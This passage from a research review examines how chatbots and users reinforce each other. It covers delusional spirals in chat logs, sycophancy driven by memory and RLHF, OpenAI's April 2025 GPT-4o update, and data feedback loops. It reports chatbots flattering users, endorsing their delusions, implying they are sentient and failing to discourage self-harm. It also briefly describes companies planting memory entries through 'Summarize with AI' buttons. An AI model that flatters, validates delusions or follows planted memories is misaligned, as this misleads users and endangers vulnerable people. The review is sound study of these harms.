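Only the influenced party's messages count as turns. For user-to-chatbot influence, n = 1 is the chatbot's next reply and n = 2 is the reply after that. The last three columns show the results of applying the formula to the average estimates.

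| Path | Strength (β) | Decay (λ) | Half-life in turns | Effect at n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. The effect never reaches its full strength of 5.68 because it decays by one step before the first reply. With no earlier delusional messages, a single one from an average user still raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21%. A delusional reply raises the chance of a delusional next message from the user from about 5% to 8%.

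The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but fades more slowly. The two curves cross where 5.68e^(−1.51n) equals 1.25e^(−0.86n), which gives

n = ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3

By the third turn, the chatbot's remaining influence on the user is larger than the user's remaining influence on the chatbot. Both are small, and much smaller than either party's influence on itself.

### How influences stack

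Influence accumulates when new delusional messages arrive before the effect of earlier ones has faded. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in consecutive replies, its influence on its own next reply is 0.95 after the first, 1.68 after the second and 2.24 after the third. The total levels off at about 4.0 because each new message then adds only as much as decay removes. The user's influence on the chatbot starts higher, at 1.25, but reaches only about 1.6 because little of each message's effect is left when the next one arrives.

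In general, the ceiling is β / (e^λ − 1) if the two parties take turns. In this model, stacking can therefore make a delusion much more persistent, but the influence cannot grow without limit.

In the actual conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.09. The other three paths averaged between 0.24 and 0.39, too close together to rank with confidence. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this self-influence alone multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going after the user has set it in motion. Self-influence had a higher average partly because the chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as the users did, which gave their influence more chances to add up.

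The chatbot's persistence affects the user only through the weaker chatbot-to-user path. Suppose an average user has endorsed a delusion in every recent message. The estimates imply about a 50% chance that her next message will also endorse it if the chatbot has not, and about a 72% chance if the chatbot has endorsed it every time. On these figures, the chatbot's encouragement adds substantially to the user's persistence, though much of that persistence would remain without it.

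The researchers also fitted a version of the model without the chatbot-to-user path, to represent the view that chatbots only echo their users. This version predicted the users' messages significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom). With about 181,000 user messages, even a weak influence would produce a very large test statistic, so the estimated strengths are a better measure of how much the path matters.

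### What the chatbots said

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes 4,761 conversations. Chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots implied that they themselves were sentient. One told a user, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." In 3.6% of messages, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user.

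The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy at more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another. Both figures are hard to compare with other studies because they include messages that merely summarize what the user has said. Such summaries made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, and many of them may not have gone beyond the facts. The chatbots often rephrased the user's idea and then extended it, telling the user that it was unique and had enormous implications. Such a reply has k above 1 in the first section's calculation.

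Chatbots often matched the user's emotional tone too. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic.

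### Why a chatbot sticks to what it has said

A chatbot's earlier replies stay in its context. If the tenth reply called the user a prophet, the eleventh continues a conversation in which the assistant talks that way.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested how a model's own words affect its later answers. Armstrong inserted a "yes" or "no" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that word, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer. The inserted answer affected the next one in all 22 models, and in most of them it changed the probability of a "yes" by an average of between 6 and 22 percentage points.

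A "yes" did not always make another "yes" more likely. In one small model, it did so for only 12% of question pairs when the model was told to answer as a survey respondent, but for 81% when it was told to be a helpful assistant. Answering "no" after a "yes" may sometimes be consistent, since a person who calls chess a sport might deny that it is mainly a hobby. The experiment shows that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, but one-word answers about chess differ greatly from thousands of messages about a sentient machine.

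Staying on one topic may also matter. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a Llama model's answer to the same question could change with the preceding conversation, generally more often when that conversation had stayed on one topic. Delusional conversations often return to a single theme for weeks.

For DelusionEval, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had models continue real transcripts from people who had been harmed. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. The rate rose to 41.1% when the context included another 350 messages from earlier in the conversation. This is good evidence that a long history can make replies worse, but the added messages came from both the user and the chatbot, so the result does not show how much the chatbot's own earlier messages contributed.

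More context can also help a model notice that something is wrong. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models the same thirty messages, one a day, from a simulated user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Three Claude models from the 4.5 generation began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem within six days. Six other models did so only from day 21 onwards, and four never did. Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognized the problem but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. The messages became more alarming over time, so the models that recognized the problem late may have been responding to the latest message rather than to the accumulated conversation.

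*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between models when it tested their replies at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns of a delusional conversation. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the worst safety scores, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Developers may also be able to interrupt the escalation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that it weakened substantially when the chatbot's replies took account of a score for delusion-related language in the user's current message.

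### Nineteen people who reported harm

The participants in the study of four paths came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The logs therefore show what a loop looks like where one seems to have occurred, but not how common such loops are, because they include nobody who had similar conversations and then lost interest. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) likewise describes the scale of AI-associated psychosis as unclear and a causal link as not yet established.

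Ten of the nineteen people mainly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. The high estimate of chatbots' influence on themselves may partly reflect GPT-4o's behavior, which many later models may not share to the same degree.

The labels are also noisy. When the language model flagged a user's message as delusional, a majority of human raters agreed in only 67% of cases. The model also read the three preceding messages before labelling each one. If a delusional message made the model more likely to flag the next, some of the apparent carry-over between messages would come from the labelling.

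Even if the labels were perfect, finding that earlier messages predict later ones would not prove that they cause them, because a worsening illness could drive both the user's messages and the replies he draws from the chatbot. An experiment would settle the question, but Mehta and colleagues rule it out as unethical.

Their model also resets every influence to zero when a new conversation starts, although the median conversation in the logs had only 14 messages. Some users found ways to carry influence from one conversation to the next. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one new conversation after another.

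## What happens over weeks of use and with memory

In a three-week trial, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not grow more certain of their views, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Tests on language models suggest that memory can make replies more agreeable, but they did not measure whether users' beliefs changed.

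### Twelve conversations in three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran the trial with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, a neutral version, a version that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had twelve conversations, about one every other day, each at least seven turns long. They picked their topics from the researchers' list of 16, which focused on questionable choices where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

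Chatbots tend to agree with users even without being told to, so the researchers had the model edit the neutral version's replies to remove any validating language. Comparing the sycophantic version with this edited neutral version comes closer to isolating the effect of agreement than the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared approval with criticism.

After each conversation, participants rated how well the chatbot had understood them and how certain they felt. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than those who used the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster. No other rating made after each conversation increased over the three weeks. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and it did not differ significantly between the two groups.

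The researchers also asked about life outside the conversations. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 (not significant) |
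| Intellectual humility | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 (not significant) |

The trial counts against the simplest version of the amplification view, in which each conversation adds a little certainty that lasts until the next. If that were right, certainty would have risen over the twelve conversations and the two groups would have diverged. However, participants could choose a new topic each time, perhaps a friend on Monday and sleep on Wednesday, so the ratings may not have tracked any single belief that the chatbot could strengthen.

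### How much is left by the next conversation

Effects add up only if part of each one lasts until the next conversation. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 1,104 Democrats talk either to a chatbot playing a typical Republican or to one that discussed cats and dogs. Right afterwards, those who had talked to the Republican chatbot felt 0.46 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than the other group. A week later the difference was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers added data from an earlier experiment, the one-week difference was 0.12 and just reached significance.

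A simple calculation suggests that even an effect that fades within days could build up somewhat in daily users. Suppose every conversation has the same immediate effect, which fades at a steady rate until 11% of it is left after a week (0.05 ÷ 0.46). The total would level off at about 1.1 times the effect of a single conversation for someone who has one conversation a week, 2.1 times for someone who has one every other day, and 3.7 times for someone who has one every day. These figures are rough, because the true effect after a week could be zero and people may respond less to the tenth conversation than to the first.

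Other effects last longer. The drop in confidence after GPT-4 argued against people's political views, for example, persisted for up to 21 days.

### How friends might lose some of their influence

The social results suggest a less direct way for a chatbot's influence to grow. People with a neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on average. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, although this group did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction.

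In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26).

A user who feels this way may stop bringing her problems to people who would disagree with her. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, losing these outside sources makes a spiral easier to start, even if the chatbot flatters her no more than before. This feedback loop would run through her friendships, and three weeks of certainty ratings might not reveal it.

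The trial supports only part of this account. Satisfaction was 0.19 points lower on a seven-point scale (5.51 compared with 5.70), and the researchers had preregistered it as an exploratory measure. Participants spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. The researchers did not measure whether participants asked friends for advice less often or gave their advice less weight. The estimate of 41% is also weaker evidence than the difference in satisfaction, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign how understood people felt.

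Many friends would also take the user's side in a quarrel with her boss. Ibrahim and colleagues considered whether participants had become less satisfied because the chatbot had turned them against the people they were complaining about. But in a further experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

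### Heavy users in a four-week trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures, whichever mode and type of conversation they were assigned.

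The finding about heavy users doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, because loneliness may also lead people to use a chatbot more. Someone whose friends have moved away may feel worse and have more time to chat. Loneliness and heavy use could also each increase the other. To find out, researchers would have to assign the amount of use as well as the type.

The trial cannot show whether people were better or worse off than they would have been without a chatbot, because every group had one. Its main outcomes also did not include political or factual beliefs. Its main lesson for studying how effects build up over time is that comparing heavy users with light ones is not enough. Such a comparison would probably find differences in beliefs too, but those differences could have existed before people started using the chatbot.

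### How a memory enters a reply

Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation, so a stronger opinion could carry over only if the participant remembered and repeated it. Memory gives it another way to carry over. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report that many chatbots now put their stored notes about a user into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In the simplest version,

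prompt = all stored notes + the user's new question

The model itself is the same for everyone. It answers two users differently because it is continuing two different texts.

Users explicitly ask for few of these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) collected 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), the system had created 96% of them without an explicit instruction from the user.

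Chatbots do not always store political opinions in memory. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers repeated political statements to ChatGPT up to ten times, and it stored nothing. When they discussed abortion with it, it saved a note after eight prompts that the user "strongly supports abortion rights". It stored their opposition to diversity programmes and their concern about vaccination only after they told it to remember them. ChatGPT's memory has changed since then, so it may now store such views more readily.

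A note in a chatbot's memory may also record a user's identity without recording her opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a model's response to a stated opinion from its response to an identity label alone. With only the label, the model has to infer the user's opinions. A Republican who supports gun control might then get arguments against it, which would pull her towards her party's position rather than strengthen her own.

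Notes can also go out of date. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests cases in which a model relies on an old belief or decision when the task calls for current information. If a user was suspicious of vaccines in March but has since changed her mind, the March note could keep drawing replies back to her old view. Memory would then preserve her suspicion or even revive it. It would amplify her suspicion only if the system wrote stronger notes as her suspicion grew and those notes produced replies that pushed her further.

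Notes in a chatbot's memory can come from someone other than the user. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies trying to plant memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons, for example by telling the model to treat the company as a trusted source. If this worked, it would bias replies towards the company's interests, whatever the user believed.

### Whether memory makes replies more agreeable

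*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

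The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile distilled from that history. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
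| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

By these estimates, a memory profile raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies that were sycophantic from under a third to about three quarters. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this kind of instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. In three models, even unrelated conversations from a public dataset raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points.

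Political replies depended more on what the model had learned about the student. The students used a four-point scale to rate how closely explanations of policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes matched their own views. Explanations written with their conversation history did not match significantly better on average. But when the model could infer a student's politics very accurately from the history, the rating was a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing. The researchers ran this test only on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, and did not use memory profiles.

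*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found that the models were more sycophantic with memory than when they read the earlier chats themselves. Turning conversations into notes was a major cause, possibly because a short note keeps the user's mistaken claim but drops the doubts and corrections that surrounded it.

A larger test by researchers at Meta found smaller effects. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with invented users. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. The changes below are averages across the models.

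| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A profile of the user | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.4 |
| A long conversation with the same or another user, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding, no profile | −1.5 |

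A profile of someone else made little difference. The user's own profile raised agreement most in GPT-4o Mini (21.4 points) and least in Claude 4.6 Opus (0.3 points). The profile had less effect when 32,000 tokens of other text came between it and the message, so a memory might influence the start of a conversation more than the end. Long text alone did not raise agreement, although Jain and colleagues saw it do so in three models. The two teams used different filler text, models and questions, which may explain the difference.

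Pulipaka and colleagues found far higher rates when they gave 18 models sets of notes about a user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. The median model let the notes bias its answer in 97.8% of the 200 cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies was sycophantic. If all the cases were equally hard and the replies independent, GPT-5.2's 59% would mean that about 26% of its individual replies were sycophantic.

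Taking the notes away reduced failures substantially, which is good evidence that memory contributed to them. Keeping only the useful notes was difficult. A strict filter that passed on only notes closely related to the question reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% on average. But on a separate set of questions where the notes were useful, it raised failures from 20% to 97%. Having another language model choose the notes preserved most of their usefulness but hardly reduced sycophancy.

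Personalization seems to matter less for questions with a definite answer. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gave nine models exam questions along with a user's wrong answer. Personalization did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models accepted the wrong answer in philosophy, or seven of the nine in law. It did increase emotional validation on more open-ended questions. A user with a mistaken view of contract law may therefore get the same correction with or without memory, but a user who asks whether she treated her sister badly may get a kinder answer with it.

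Together, the tests suggest that memory often makes chatbots agree more with users, though how much more depends heavily on the model, the instructions and the kind of question. They do not show that memory makes replies more extreme than the user's own view. If a remembered opinion only makes the chatbot more likely to agree, k stays at 1 in the calculation from the first section, and the user's position need not change.

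### The missing trial

A trial that could settle the matter would let people use an ordinary chatbot for whatever they liked, with memory on, for several months. Researchers would measure participants' political and factual beliefs, their certainty, and their dislike of the other party several times, because a single survey at the end could not distinguish steady growth from a shift that stopped after the first week. Another survey some weeks after the trial would show how much of any change lasted.

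Random assignment to four groups would allow these comparisons.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot with memory on or off | Whether memory adds to the effect |
| Ordinary chatbot or one told to give several perspectives, both with memory on | Whether the default replies push people in a direction that balanced replies would not |
| Ordinary chatbot with memory on or no chatbot provided | What having the chatbot does overall |

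The three views make the same predictions for weeks of use as for a single conversation, except that the amplification view also predicts that the effect will grow from month to month, and grow more when memory is on.

A brief search found no trial of this kind that had begun or reported results, although one may be under way. The closest match is a proposal, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, for a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 adults. One group would use a chatbot freely, another would use the same model instructed to present several perspectives, and a third would have no access to it. The researchers would measure confidence, affective polarization and opinions on eight to ten policy areas at the start and the end, and repeat the attitude questions after three months. The experiment would not compare memory on and off.

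It might also be too small. With 300 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. Switching on X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take about 1,100 people per group. Adjusting for people's initial opinions could reduce this to about 400 if those opinions strongly predict the later ones (a correlation of 0.8). Both figures would need to be higher to allow for dropouts.

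The group without a chatbot would be the hardest to run, because its members could use another one, as the proposal acknowledges. The result would also depend on what they did instead. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, by benmtappin, makes the general point that a chatbot does not have one fixed effect. A mildly flattering chatbot might look moderating if people in that group spent the time reading partisan posts, but harmful if they talked to well-informed friends. Comparing memory on with memory off would avoid much of this problem, since both groups would have the same chatbot.

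## Whether user choice and training push chatbots towards agreement

Training on people's ratings can make a chatbot agree with users more than the facts warrant, and OpenAI believes something like this happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. However, people do not seem to want ever more agreement, and chatbots have not clearly become more sycophantic since 2024. There is also a slower feedback loop, in which text shaped by chatbots is used to train later ones. This loop would tend to make users more alike.

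### How ratings can teach agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually compare two replies to the same message, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. The reward model then scores the chatbot's replies during training. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, it will score those replies higher.

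Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 comparisons, collected by Anthropic, in which raters chose between two replies. (This is a different team from Sharma, Liao and Xiao, who ran the search experiments.) They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how much each feature mattered to the raters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

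Six points may sound harmless, but training can enlarge a small preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a model sometimes agrees with a user's false claim and sometimes corrects it. In the simplest case, all the agreeing replies get one score and all the correcting replies get another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

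new odds = old odds × e^(β × (score for agreeing − score for correcting))

Here β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high-scoring replies. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 56% of the time, the standard method sets the difference between the two replies' scores at ln(56/44), or about 0.24. A model that agreed with 30% of false claims before training would then change as follows:

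| β | False claims the model agrees with |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 83% |

The starting rate and the values of β are invented, and the raters' preference is the same in every row. If the raters had preferred corrections by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to about 4% in the last row.

The effect is small when the model is nearly certain of the right answer, because it produces almost no agreeing replies for training to reinforce. But a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase agreement under strong training, even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this changed the language models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

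Sharma and colleagues got more mixed results with the reward model behind Claude 2. As they selected more strongly for high-scoring replies, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They got more truthful replies when they gave the reward model a conversation where the user explicitly asked for the truth.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since examined three sets of ratings, including the Anthropic one, and found a weaker preference for agreement than is usually claimed. The table shows how the preferred reply compared with the rejected one.

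| Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers for Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena visitors favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference therefore depends on who rates the replies and what they are asked to judge. Even ratings that mostly reward warranted agreement could train a model to agree whether or not the user is right.

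Developers can also use a language model as the rater. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues with a small Llama model, grading rules that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that downplayed them. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

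### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

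A change in weights can have this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points below an honest one on the main signal and 3 points above it on thumbs ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply is 1 point behind overall (0.8 × −2 + 0.2 × 3). If the two signals have equal weight, it is half a point ahead. The difference between the scores in the formula above has changed sign, so further training now increases flattery instead of reducing it.

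The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly wrong. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reaction, and later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so it could not reveal a fault that users enjoyed.

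OpenAI first changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the earlier version. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users opt in to early trials. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and let users choose among several default personalities.

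This is the clearest public example of user feedback making a chatbot more agreeable, but it rests on the company's own early assessment. OpenAI did not report results comparing versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. It also gave no evidence on whether users' beliefs changed. The quick withdrawal shows that a developer can interrupt the loop when the flattery is obvious, but a milder increase might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

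### What users prefer

Ratings will keep pushing chatbots towards agreement only if users want more of it than they already get. Three teams tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 Americans discuss a personal situation with the agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots from the three-week trial. The chatbots were unlabelled, and each conversation lasted three turns. When asked which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the agreeing one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that theirs was the most objective.

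In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people discussed personal disputes in live conversations with approving or critical chatbots. They rated the approving chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality than the critical one's. They also trusted the approving chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little reason to reduce sycophancy.

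The thirty-decision experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is evidence against the idea that users prefer more agreeable chatbots. After about 10,000 conversations, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the default one and 0.03 points less enjoyable, on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Participants had some reason to answer honestly, because a small share of them got the chatbot they asked for.

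The three teams offered people different choices.

| Team | Less agreeable option | More agreeable option | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to treat the user's actions as unjustified | Told to treat them as justified | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, with validating language removed, or challenging | Told to agree | More agreeable |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | Told to be more sycophantic | Default, slightly |

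All three results can hold if people like validation only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. Suppose that level is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that a chatbot loses points of appeal equal to the square of its distance from 6. A neutral chatbot at 0 loses 36 points, a default one at 5 loses 1, and a very sycophantic one at 8 loses 4. People would then like the default chatbot best, the very sycophantic one second, and the neutral one least.

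The subject of the conversation may also explain the difference. Most of the thirty decisions affected participants' pay, which gave people a reason to value accuracy, while someone describing a painful situation may mainly want sympathy. Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering people all three levels of validation for the same personal problem, which none of these experiments did.

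If users do have a preferred level of agreement, training on their ratings should raise chatbots' agreement to about that level and no further, unless users come to want more validation as they get used to it. But the level they prefer could still be higher than the facts warrant.

Average preferences also don't reflect every user's, since 45.4% of the participants in the choice experiment preferred the neutral or the challenging chatbot. Letting each user pick a personality would suit these different preferences better, but users who want agreement could then get more of it. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that such choices will reduce sycophancy much, because most of their participants chose the agreeing chatbot even after trying the others.

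The three experiments ended conversations after three turns, eight turns or four minutes, so they can't show whether sycophancy keeps people talking. That would matter most to a company that sells advertising in its chatbot, which might profit from longer conversations even if users rated them slightly lower.

### What companies supply

To see whether chatbots are becoming more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 has been small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if that trend continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot, which did not push people's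 decisions apart.

That test covered only first replies about economic decisions, so it could have missed changes in how models handle personal quarrels or long conversations. It would also have missed a temporary increase like the one in GPT-4o. *The Granularity Gap* found a longer-lasting rise and fall in Google's Gemini models. Without added guardrails, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in the 2.0 generation to 2.64 in the 2.5 generation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged across all guardrail conditions, the best model of the 3.0 generation scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.43). A Gemini model did the scoring, but the pattern suggests developers' decisions about each generation can matter more than any steady trend.

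The thirty-decision experiment also gives some support to the claim that competition rewards good answers. Participants rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, almost three times the difference between the two levels of sycophancy. They asked for a chatbot most often on decisions where they later found it useful, but no more often on decisions where it pushed opposite sides apart than on other decisions. Chatbots had a stronger moderating effect on people who used AI at least weekly than on others, so there was no sign that heavy users were especially vulnerable.

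### When a model's output becomes training data

Chatbots can also influence later models through the text and labels that people post online. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a model whose developer repeatedly retrains it on a growing collection of examples. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. The researchers call a training method uniformly faithful if the model's bias always stays within some small amount, δ, of the bias in its training data. They proved that, however many rounds follow, the model's bias can then differ from that of the original human data by at most

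δ × (m + k) / m

This is because each retraining can add as much as δ to the bias, while new human examples dilute the bias that has built up. Let q be the share of new examples that the model labels, and M the most extra bias the model can settle at. The training data then has an extra bias of qM, because the human examples add none. Retraining adds at most δ to this, so M = qM + δ, which gives M = δ/(1 − q). The limit is 2δ if people label half the new examples and 5δ if they label a fifth. If they label none, there is no limit.

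Whether δ is small depends on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will label everyone a nurse, and adding its labels to the data will make the imbalance worse. A model that says "nurse" two thirds of the time will preserve the original proportion. (The network in the experiment with sad and happy faces similarly exaggerated the more common answer.)

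In one experiment, half the images showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share of images that the model classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, even though the model labelled 80% of the new examples. Another experiment used photographs of activities in which 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model labelled 90% of these people female, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. In activities where most people were labelled male, the bias towards male labels grew.

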